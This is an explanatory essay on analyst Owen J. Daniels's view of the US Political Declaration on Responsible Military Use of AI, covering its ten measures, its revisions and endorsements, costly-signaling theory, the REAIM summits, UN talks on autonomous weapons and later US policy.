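# Owen J. Daniels on the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

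## What is the Political Declaration, and who is Owen Daniels?

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is an international statement on how armed forces should develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November, when the first group of other states publicly endorsed it. The two-page revised text contains ten measures, six commitments and working definitions of AI and autonomy. It is not legally binding. Fifty-eight states had endorsed it by late November 2024, but China and Russia had not.

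Owen J. Daniels, an American analyst who has commented on the declaration, is Associate Director of Analysis and an Andrew W. Marshall Fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center, where he leads work on AI governance. According to CSET, he earlier worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses on subjects including norms for autonomous weapons and the ethics of military AI. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank where he is a nonresident senior fellow, also lists a book on AI and warfare, which Polity Press planned to publish in late 2026. CSET's list of his work runs from Ukraine to Chinese technology policy but contains no study devoted to the declaration. His comments on it are scattered, and are most likely to be found in a CSET study of how policymakers can credibly reveal their intentions in AI and a December 2023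 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Both deal with costly signals, meaning statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. Kahn (2024), a colleague at CSET, did write a full essay on the declaration, *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, which argues that the declaration fills a gap in the governance of AI.

### What the declaration covers

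The declaration applies to everything an armed force does with AI. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, warn that its term "military AI capabilities" is not a euphemism for AI-enabled weapons. The term includes weapons, but also software that helps commanders decide, systems that combine intelligence data, and programs for payroll, recruiting and promotion. Only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, worked on the declaration; Chris Jenks is a senior legal adviser in the US Army. They wrote their commentary to promote the declaration, so it is a good guide to what American officials meant but not to the text's weaknesses.

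Autonomous weapon systems are one part of this field. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human intervention. Not everyone accepts that definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what the term means. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) bases its proposed definition on whether AI takes part in targeting, advising or decision-making, which could include software that doesn't fire a weapon. The declaration does not define autonomous weapons. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree, in which a system runs without further human intervention once activated. It describes AI as machines doing work that would otherwise require human intelligence.

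Kahn counts this breadth as a main strength. She argues that the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons deal with only a fraction of military AI, while civilian initiatives such as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 leave out military uses. But a measure that covers both missiles and payroll programs cannot be very exact. Six of the ten measures use "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each state decides for itself what counts as appropriate.

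### The ten measures

Measure A is general: states should ensure that their military organizations adopt and implement the principles. The rest are more specific.

Under measure B, states should take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI consistent with international law, particularly international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and includes the protection of civilians. Steene and Jenks say that training and channels for reporting violations would also count. States should also consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians, which Steene and Jenks take to mean protection beyond what the law requires.

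Under Measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications. The measure does not mention use, which Steene and Jenks place under the measures on law, care and training.

Under measure D, states should take proactive steps to minimize unintended bias. The measure is limited to "unintended" bias because an army might knowingly build a preference into promotion software, for instance to promote more air defense officers or people with language skills. The standard is to "minimize" unintended bias because, on Steene and Jenks's account, nobody could eliminate it completely.

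Measures E and G cover care and training. Relevant personnel should exercise appropriate care, and those who use a system or approve its use should be trained to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments in context. The training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. In *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, Kimball and Giacomo (2024) asked Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, about press reports that Israel used an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza without careful human review. Stewart would not speak to the reports but agreed that states should take steps to prevent automation bias.

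**Auditability.** Under measure F, a state's own defense personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that this gives outsiders no right to inspect a system. A foreign government therefore can't use measure F to check whether an endorsing state keeps its word.

**Defined uses and testing.** Under Measure H, a system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and under Measure I, testing should cover those uses throughout the system's life. For systems that keep learning after deployment, states should check, for example by monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded. Stewart said officials had in mind a military that designs an AI system for one setting, then moves it to another during operations without changing it. Steene and Jenks want testing to be more rigorous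 when a failure could do more damage.

Measure J covers safeguards, meaning the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to respond to unintended behavior, for example by disengaging or deactivating a system. It also applies beyond weapons, and Steene and Jenks give the example of the automatic self-destruct system on a space-launch vehicle, which reacts faster than a human monitor could.

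The six commitments follow the measures and use "will" instead of "should". Endorsing states will implement the measures, make their commitment public, and release "appropriate information" about implementation. They will also support other efforts toward responsible use, keep talking to one another, refine or add measures, and promote the measures to other states.

### From twelve practices to ten

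Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the February 2023 list of twelve practices. The November version kept ten of them, nearly all with altered wording, dropped the one on nuclear weapons, and moved the last, on continued discussions, into the commitments.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | "effective steps" | "appropriate steps", plus a sentence on protecting civilians |
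| Nuclear weapons | human control and involvement in decisions on their use | absent |
| Senior oversight | "all" AI with high-consequence applications | no "all"; oversight should be effective and appropriate |
| Principles | adopt, publish and implement | adopt and implement |
| Care by personnel | includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | phrase absent |
| Bias | "deliberate steps" | "proactive steps" |
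| Methods and data | auditable | transparent and auditable, for defense personnel |
| Training | capabilities and limitations | the same, plus automation bias |
| Deactivation | an ability that states should design into systems | an example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Continued discussions | a practice, with exports on the agenda | a commitment, with no mention of exports |

Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, judged that every change apart from the nuclear one was either an improvement or very minor. This is too generous to the November text, although its additions on transparency and automation bias are improvements. Under the February text, states were to build systems that people could switch off, but the November text made this one option among several. It also dropped the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is the central formula of the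 Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons. Measure G keeps some of the idea by asking for "context-informed judgments", but it is a measure about training. Depp is also mistaken that the states abandoned the pledge to keep discussing implementation, which is the fourth of the six commitments. They dropped only the plan to discuss how the practices should apply to exports of military AI.

The nuclear provision was the largest loss. The February text had asked states to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Depp says the provision was removed because many of the states joining the declaration did not want to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. This is plausible, but it is the only documented explanation, and he names no government and cites no official statement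 to support it. Kahn records the removal without explaining it, and Steene and Jenks do not mention it.

The change in the text did not change American policy on this point. Depp notes that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government's statement of its nuclear policy, already contained the commitment, and that the United States had made a nearly identical joint statement with France and Britain. Both Depp and Kahn wanted the nuclear powers to take up the issue separately.

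### Pentagon origins

Most of the declaration's content was already US Defense Department policy. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), in the *American Journal of International Law*, traces that policy back to the department's 2018 AI strategy. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. A 2021 memorandum and a 2022 implementation plan turned these principles into instructions for the department, and NATO adopted a similar set in October 2021.

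Several of the declaration's measures match the principles. Steene and Jenks say the measure on bias comes from the principle of equity, under which the department takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". Traceability corresponds to the measure on auditing, reliability to the measures on defined uses and testing, and governability to the measure on disengaging or deactivating a system.

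The other source is Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which it issued in 2012 and updated on January 25, 2023, three weeks before the launch of the declaration. The directive is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. With some exceptions, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon system before formal development begins and again before forces receive it. Steene and Jenks cite these reviews as an example of what measure C means in practice. The directive is much narrower than the declaration because it covers only weapons, but it is much more specific about who has to approve what.

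The government that wrote it can also change it. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an updated version within 90 days, while a Senate committee backed a bill to write the 2023 version into law.

Accounts of who wrote the declaration differ slightly. The University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement* names Michael Horowitz, a Penn professor who was then a deputy assistant secretary of defense. Steene and Jenks credit a number of people in the Defense and State Departments, along with allies and partners. Both may be right, if Horowitz drafted a text that others then negotiated.

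### Legal status

The declaration does not add to or change states' obligations under international law, as Steene and Jenks point out. Endorsing states were already bound by the treaties they had joined and by the fundamental principles of the law of armed conflict, which apply to every state as customary law. The word "will" in the six commitments expresses a political promise, and breaking that promise does not breach a treaty.

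Stewart gave two reasons for starting with a non-binding declaration: AI changes so quickly that a treaty could lock states into terms that soon become outdated, and governments have not agreed on a definition of AI to put in one. She did not rule out a binding agreement "eventually". *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, in the *American Journal of International Law*, gives a less neutral explanation. It points out that a non-binding approach leaves militaries flexibility and implies that existing law is good enough, which many states dispute.

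### Which states have endorsed it

The United States presented the declaration on February 16, 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023) quoted Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, inviting "all states" to join. No other government publicly joined for more than eight months.

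The number of endorsing states then rose quickly. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements on November 1, 2023. Kahn counts 31 and Steene and Jenks count 32, probably because one count includes the United States. On November 13, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45. Kahn counted 49 in January 2024, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 54 when the endorsing states first met that March. The latest figure that can be confirmed is 58, only four more than in March, which the University of Pennsylvania took from the State Department's website on November 27, 2024.

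By Depp's account, more than half of the endorsing states in March 2024 were European, but the group also included Japan, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic. Britain, France and Germany have endorsed the declaration. Ukraine and Israel were on the list by November 2024, although that spring Depp had counted Israel among the states that had not endorsed it.

As of the November 2024 count, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had not endorsed the declaration. China's absence is more telling than Russia's, because China had accepted a general call to action on responsible military AI at the same summit in The Hague, to which Russia was not invited. In March 2024 Depp also listed several other countries that had not endorsed the declaration: India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers; Norway, a NATO ally; and the Philippines, where he expected the United States to want to base autonomous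 systems.

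## What does Daniels think the declaration achieves, and where does he see its limits?

Daniels's clearest comment on the declaration is a few sentences long and appears in CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, eight of the center's researchers each answered one question about President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which pressed defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, within rules meant to protect rights and keep its use lawful. Daniels answered the question about what the memorandum would mean for national security.

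Daniels thought the memorandum would push agencies to look for new uses of AI in the near term, though they would first have to reform how they buy it. In the long term, he thought, it "reinforces other costly signals" that Washington had sent to allies, partners and competitors about its intention to develop military AI responsibly. He listed the declaration, the Pentagon's ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 among the earlier initiatives that the memorandum bolsters. He said it "remains to be seen" whether competitors would take such signals at face value or make similar commitments.

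Daniels credits the declaration with helping to tell other governments what the United States intends. He does not say that it has changed how any armed force behaves. He also doubts whether competitors will believe the American promises and whether they will imitate them, which are separate questions. Beijing could believe the promises and still decline to make its own, or distrust them and adopt similar testing rules anyway because unreliable weapons endanger the troops who use them. The number of endorsing states does not settle either question, since the main competitors are not among them.

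He takes it for granted that armed forces will use AI. GZERO Media (2024) quoted him that same week as calling its use in future operations "both inevitable and generally accepted today". The publisher's description of Daniels's *AI and the Future of War* (2026), due out on November 27, is consistent with this view. According to the description, AI is helping militaries realize uses that planners foresaw long ago, but old difficulties, such as getting people and machines to work together, still prevent any fundamental change in warfare. Leaders therefore have a "narrowing window" in which to develop safe, governable systems and an international understanding of responsible use. This supports agreeing on norms soon, but the description does not mention the declaration or specify which norms he prefers.

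### Why a promise needs a price

In a 2024 comment, Daniels calls the declaration a costly signal but does not explain what makes it costly. He had developed the general idea in *Decoding Intentions*, a study he published with Andrew Imbrie and Helen Toner at CSET in October 2023. He returned to the subject that December in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) describes that article as discussing Biden's executive order on AI and the need for clear signals in AI policy, and does not connect it with the declaration.

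A careful military and a reckless one both gain if rivals think them careful. Both will therefore promise to be careful, and rivals learn almost nothing from the promise. Scholars of international relations call such statements cheap talk. Costly signals are supposed to solve this problem, because a promise becomes informative when it requires a sacrifice that an insincere government would be unwilling to make.

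In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to make a signal costly, tying hands and sunk costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs and reducible costs. He derived all four from whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the amount depends on what the sender does next. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the scheme to AI.

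| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI examples in *Decoding Intentions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later | the sender pays nothing | policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | at the start | none | licensing rules for algorithms, large investments in test facilities |
| Installment costs | later | none | continued verification of AI systems, accounting for the use of AI chips in data centers |
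| Reducible costs | at the start | the sender can recover some of the cost | more interpretable models, work on AI investment standards, alternative system designs |

The differences matter because only some of these costs can give a state a reason to keep its promise. Suppose the state would gain *g* by breaking it. If the state has tied its hands, it loses *c* when it breaks the promise, so it has reason to keep its word only if *c* is larger than *g*. A sunk cost *s* does not change the choice. The state ends up with −*s* if it keeps its word and *g* − *s* if it doesn't, so it still gains by breaking the promise. Installments that the state cannot escape cancel out in the same way. The state recovers a reducible cost *r* in full by keeping its word, so it ends up with 0 if it does and *g* − *r* if it doesn't, and is better off keeping its word if *r* is larger than *g*.

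A rival can still learn something from sunk costs and installment costs, but only if a government that planned to cheat would not have thought them worth paying.

Most real signals mix several mechanisms. Quek gives the example of a nuclear base that the United States builds abroad to show that it will defend an ally. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost. Bomb shelters for civilians are a reducible cost, because the government pays for them now and suffers less if war comes. Quek finds the same logic in the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, and Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Both steps reduced the harm the United States would suffer in a war, without making an American victory more likely. The hospital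 report was among the intelligence that reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, just before he wrote to propose a settlement.

The AI company Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated this as an installment cost. Their AI examples of reducible costs are harder to match to the definition. An armed force that pays extra for a model whose workings its staff can inspect might later spend less on finding faults, but the report's summary does not explain where the saving comes from, or why a state that broke its promises would lose it.

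### How costly is the declaration?

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* does not name the declaration. It describes the report's first case study, on military AI and autonomy, as an examination of signaling by major powers, but the report came out before the declaration was revised and other states began endorsing it. Placing the declaration among the four mechanisms is therefore an inference from their definitions.

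By those definitions, the declaration mostly ties hands. It began as an American policy statement, and it publicly commits endorsing states to test their systems. Both kinds of commitment are among the report's examples of tying hands.

However, the declaration binds governments only loosely. A government that breaks it risks only its reputation, and only if somebody notices. The vague wording and the lack of outside audits make detection unlikely. Depp nevertheless valued the declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus.

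Carrying out the measures would cost real money, but a state can endorse the declaration without spending any. Test ranges are sunk costs, and testing a system throughout its life means paying in installments. Quek distinguishes installments that a sender must keep paying from those it can stop paying, and argues that the second kind may need tied hands to support it. Nearly all the future spending that the declaration implies is the kind a state can stop. The credibility of that spending therefore depends on the same reputational promise that the spending was supposed to strengthen.

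Daniels could reply that he did not present the declaration as a signal that works alone. He grouped it with the Pentagon's ethical principles and Directive 3000.09, whose senior reviews impose delay and paperwork on weapons programs. A president who abandoned all of these would have to disown several public positions at once. But one government issued every item on his list and can revise those that are its own policy. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge of National Security?* (2026) reports that President Trump replaced the Biden memorandum in June 2026, less than two years after Daniels had counted it as reinforcement.

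### Mixed and misread signals

Most of what Daniels and his co-authors wrote about limits concerns signals in general. They compare today's signaling with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Many more people and organizations now send messages that a foreign government might read as signals, some of them unintentionally. In the CSET report, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner warn that officials may also misinterpret a signal because they lack the context to judge what a technology can do.

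The reaction to the 2024 memorandum is a small example. A day after its release, Global Times' *Biden's memorandum on AI to disrupt cooperation, warn experts* (2024) called it a "hegemonic act of securing a dominant position". Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper known for hostile commentary, so the article is poor evidence of what Chinese officials privately concluded. Still, its reading had some basis in the document. Daniels's colleague Hanna Dohmen wrote in the same CSET collection that the memorandum was meant partly to stop rivals like China from using AI to undermine American competitiveness. A reader in Beijing could find both a promise of restraint and a plan to stay ahead in it, and had little reason to give the promise more weight.

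The report also warns of hypocrisy when it discusses "democratic AI", the American effort to build human rights, civil liberties and privacy into the technology. Such signals can alienate partners who do not share those values, and they expose the United States to criticism when it falls short. The authors don't apply this warning to the declaration. But Daniels's 2024 comment describes the military signals as promises to respect democratic values and human rights, so careless use of AI by American forces could also invite a charge of hypocrisy.

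Secrecy is another limit, because a government that wants to convince a rival that it tests its weapons properly has to reveal something about the weapons or the tests, which may help the rival defeat them. CSET lists the tension between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs policymakers have to manage, and recommends that they consider whether to reveal a capability, how, and through which channels. The declaration leaves these decisions to each state, which probably made it easier for governments to endorse but also weakens the signal.

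Private companies complicate signaling because they lead much of the innovation in AI, and their interests may differ from those of their home governments. If a government promises caution while its suppliers advertise speed, foreign observers have to guess which message to believe, whereas matching messages can make a commitment more credible. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner conclude that signals are necessary even though they are noisy. They suggest rehearsing them in tabletop exercises and in dialogues with allies and competitors, so that each side learns how the other reads its signals before a crisis.

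### Does paying more make people believe you?

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All of them read that Country X and Country Z were disputing a piece of territory, and that X had threatened war unless Z withdrew. Quek randomly assigned each person to one mechanism and one level of cost (0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly").

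In the tied-hands version, for instance, X would pay the cost only if it failed to carry out its threat. In the reducible-costs version, X had already paid and would get everything back if it carried out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to follow through, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost | High cost against no cost |
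|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | p = 0.035 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | p < 0.001 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | p = 0.147 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | p < 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the cost had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Quek states in his abstract that every mechanism can improve credibility when costs are high, but the evidence for installment costs is weak. A high installment cost did better than a low one (p = 0.040) but not clearly better than no cost. Quek suggests that people discount future costs.

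When the cost was low, only reducible costs made a threat more believable. With each of the other mechanisms, a low-cost signal made the threat slightly less believable than a free one did, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve, because the receiver sees that the sender could have sent a costlier signal and chose not to.

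If the declaration ties a government's hands but the government would lose little by breaking it, the closest condition in the experiment produced no gain in credibility. This suggests that a weak public commitment may be no better than none.

The comparison is loose, though. Quek tested threats of war, while the declaration is a promise of good conduct. His participants were ordinary Americans judging invented countries, not Chinese or Russian officials, although he cites another study in which elite participants responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. The wording also seems to have affected the ratings a great deal. The threat that cost nothing was in substance the same in all four experiments, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is almost three times the gain that a high cost produced for tied hands. It is therefore safer to compare results within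 a mechanism than between mechanisms.

Historical research also gives reason to doubt the theory of tied hands, which depends on audience costs, the punishment that voters or foreign governments impose on a leader who backs down. Quek cites a 2012 study by Marc Trachtenberg of a dozen crises between great powers, which found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

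### Reassuring a rival

Fearon and Quek focused mainly on threats. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) adapt the same four mechanisms to reassurance, which is closer to what the declaration attempts. They imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten other states' survival, and ask whether it could persuade its adversaries that it would not use it to threaten them. If it couldn't, an adversary might attack first.

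They return to two difficulties throughout their analysis. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a promise made today has to hold in a future where the United States is much stronger and has far more to gain by breaking it. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds.

Tying hands works poorly under these conditions. American voters may see no reason to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States profits from it, and foreign governments may have lost the power to retaliate. Sunk costs and installment costs work no better. An aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from being believed, so it will accept the same costs and wait. Reducible costs look more promising to Patell and Guest because they work even if a broken promise outrages no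 one. The United States could, for example, place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than what it would gain by doing so, and no government has much experience with such an arrangement.

The declaration covers smaller matters, such as testing and training. A government gains less by skimping on tests than by dominating its rivals, so modest damage to its reputation might sometimes be enough to deter it. Patell and Guest also cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, and they note that a state's assurances are easier to believe if it has a reputation for restraint. Even in their extreme case, they think reassurance becomes more feasible when adversaries are unsure what the United States can or wants to do. The United States would then only have to lower their fear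 below the point at which they would attack, and several imperfect measures together might achieve that.

Their point about changing intentions applies almost directly to the declaration. An adversary who fully believed the Biden administration in 2023 still had to consider what the next administration would do. Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, treats credible reassurance about AI as an unsolved problem. He expects that if it stays unsolved, militaries and companies will cut more corners on safety for fear that others will take advantage of them.

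Patell and Guest put some hope in regular diplomacy as a way to handle changes of government. Private assurances are easy to give and so prove little, but frequent contact gives each side fresh evidence of what the other's current officials intend. The declaration provides for such talks only among endorsing states, which leaves out China and Russia.

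## How have other states and later US policy responded?

In 2024 Daniels left open whether competitors would believe the American signals and whether they would make similar commitments. Votes and endorsements are evidence only on the second question. China endorsed one very general statement on military AI in February 2023 but neither of the two that followed. Russia has voted against even a mild UN resolution on the subject. The United States has given up positions it held when Daniels was writing, so competitors now have fewer American commitments to match.

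### Three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, and neither the United States nor China has hosted one. Courthouse News Service reported that 60 countries joined a 25-point Call to Action at the end of the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, while 20 others that attended did not. China and the United States both joined. Under the Call, humans should remain responsible and accountable for decisions when armed forces use AI. Much of the rest of the text (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) invites states, companies and academics to keep talking. China gave up very little by signing, so little can be inferred about its intentions from its signature.

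China dropped out at the Seoul summit in September 2024, where it was one of thirty countries that declined to sign the Blueprint for Action. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reports that 96 countries attended and 61 signed. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) also gives the figure of 61.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed its Pathways to Action at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Others joined later. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) counts 39 endorsements, and *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from Singapore's RSIS, counts 40 by February 26. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

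| Summit | States attending | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | about 80 | 60 at the close | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 at the close, later 45 | no | no |

The Spanish list includes Norway, Pakistan and the Philippines. In March 2024, Depp counted all three among the states that had not joined the American declaration. Poland and the three Baltic states are not on the Spanish list.

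Pathways to Action is more practical than its predecessors. REAIM (2026) invites states to tie each system to the uses they have tested it for, keep audit trails, report incidents and appoint a national official to coordinate the work. It also suggests that governments share their methods of legal review, visit one another's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. All of this is voluntary and subject to national security, but visits would let foreign officials see something for themselves, which the declaration's measure on auditing does not.

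Just Security points out that no government officially explained its choice. Delegates said tension between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitate to sign any joint agreement. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Just Security also links the absences to the more specific text. That may be right for the United States, but China had already refused the 2024 Blueprint, which the same article describes as a broad outline. RSIS adds that the summit was months late and so lost momentum. It rejects the idea that a competing UN process drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions.

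Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" between responsible limits and the fear of falling behind. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better without restraint whatever the other side does, so a government has no reason to match a rival's promise even if it believes it. In that case, China would not have accepted similar limits even if it had fully believed the American signal. Much of the declaration doesn't fit this description, since an army gains from testing its own weapons even if its rivals never test theirs. The description better fits limits on what weapons may do, which are the subject of the UN talks.

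### The treaty route

Many governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons, which the declaration was never meant to provide. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) blames this rule for the lack of results and accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting it.

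In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", according to Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons that year. No state can veto the Assembly's resolutions, but they aren't legally binding. The 2024 resolution passed in the Assembly's disarmament committee by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The November 2025 vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In 2026 support rose to 163 states, according to the coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

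The American position changed on a separate resolution about military AI in general. The United States voted for it in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the committee approved a similar text in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and that the United States voted against it alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That is a strong objection to a text that encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and provided for three days of discussion in 2026.

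On the same day, the United States voted against a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution, which passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. The first version of the American declaration had contained much the same promise. Washington may still support that principle, because a government can reject a resolution for its other provisions. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

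In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries in the CCW talks agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. The parties then met in Geneva from November 16 to 21 for a review conference, where they could decide whether to start negotiating. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked them by video for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

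Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets, which mark disagreement, around every operative part of the draft. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still provided that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The parties ultimately agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

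*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, gives 2028 as the new target. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favorably. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by 2026, but that year the parties would not agree to start negotiating one.

The evidence that Washington was willing to let the talks fail is weaker than Løvold's headline suggests. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames Moscow and Washington together in the headline, but nearly all the objections he describes in detail are Russian. He does say that both delegations weakened the text earlier in the week. KSL likewise reports that advocates blamed the obstruction largely on Russia but counted the United States among the states that want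 fewer restrictions.

### Principles or prohibitions?

Treaty advocates criticized the American declaration from the day it was released. In the Arms Control Association's statement *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (February 16, 2023), analyst Shannon Bugos traced the initiative to the CCW, where many states supported a binding ban and the United States and other advanced militaries resisted one. Her colleague Michael Klare called the principles comprehensive and commendable but not readily enforceable. He argued that any state could endorse them, claim to comply and then "violate them with impunity".

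Klare was calling the declaration cheap talk, in the terms of the theory Daniels uses. The Association still called it a positive signal, but objected that Washington offered principles while resisting negotiations on binding rules.

Biden's officials thought a treaty was premature but did not rule one out. In its 2025 statement at the UN, however, the Trump administration treated international governance of AI as a danger in itself, a position that does not support a treaty or the declaration.

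Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, make a better case for rules on responsible use. They argue that armed forces are already fielding AI and want to learn how to use it safely. Diplomats who focus on restrictions may end up regulating systems that no longer resemble those in service, while soldiers work under haphazard policies or none. Both have a stake in the argument, since Horowitz helped create the declaration and Kahn has championed it.

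Klare is right that nobody can enforce the declaration, but making the rules binding would solve only part of the problem. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate". Compliance would also be hard to check, because an inspector can count missiles but can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for human approval. But a treaty could ban a defined kind of weapon, which would leave a government less room for excuses than the declaration's "appropriate" steps do.

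### American policy since 2025

The declaration now seems largely dormant. Writing just after the A Coruña summit, Horowitz and Kahn mention the training and advice for other militaries "previously done" under it and suggest that REAIM take on that work. They do not report that Washington has withdrawn. They also note that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller in A Coruña than in Seoul.

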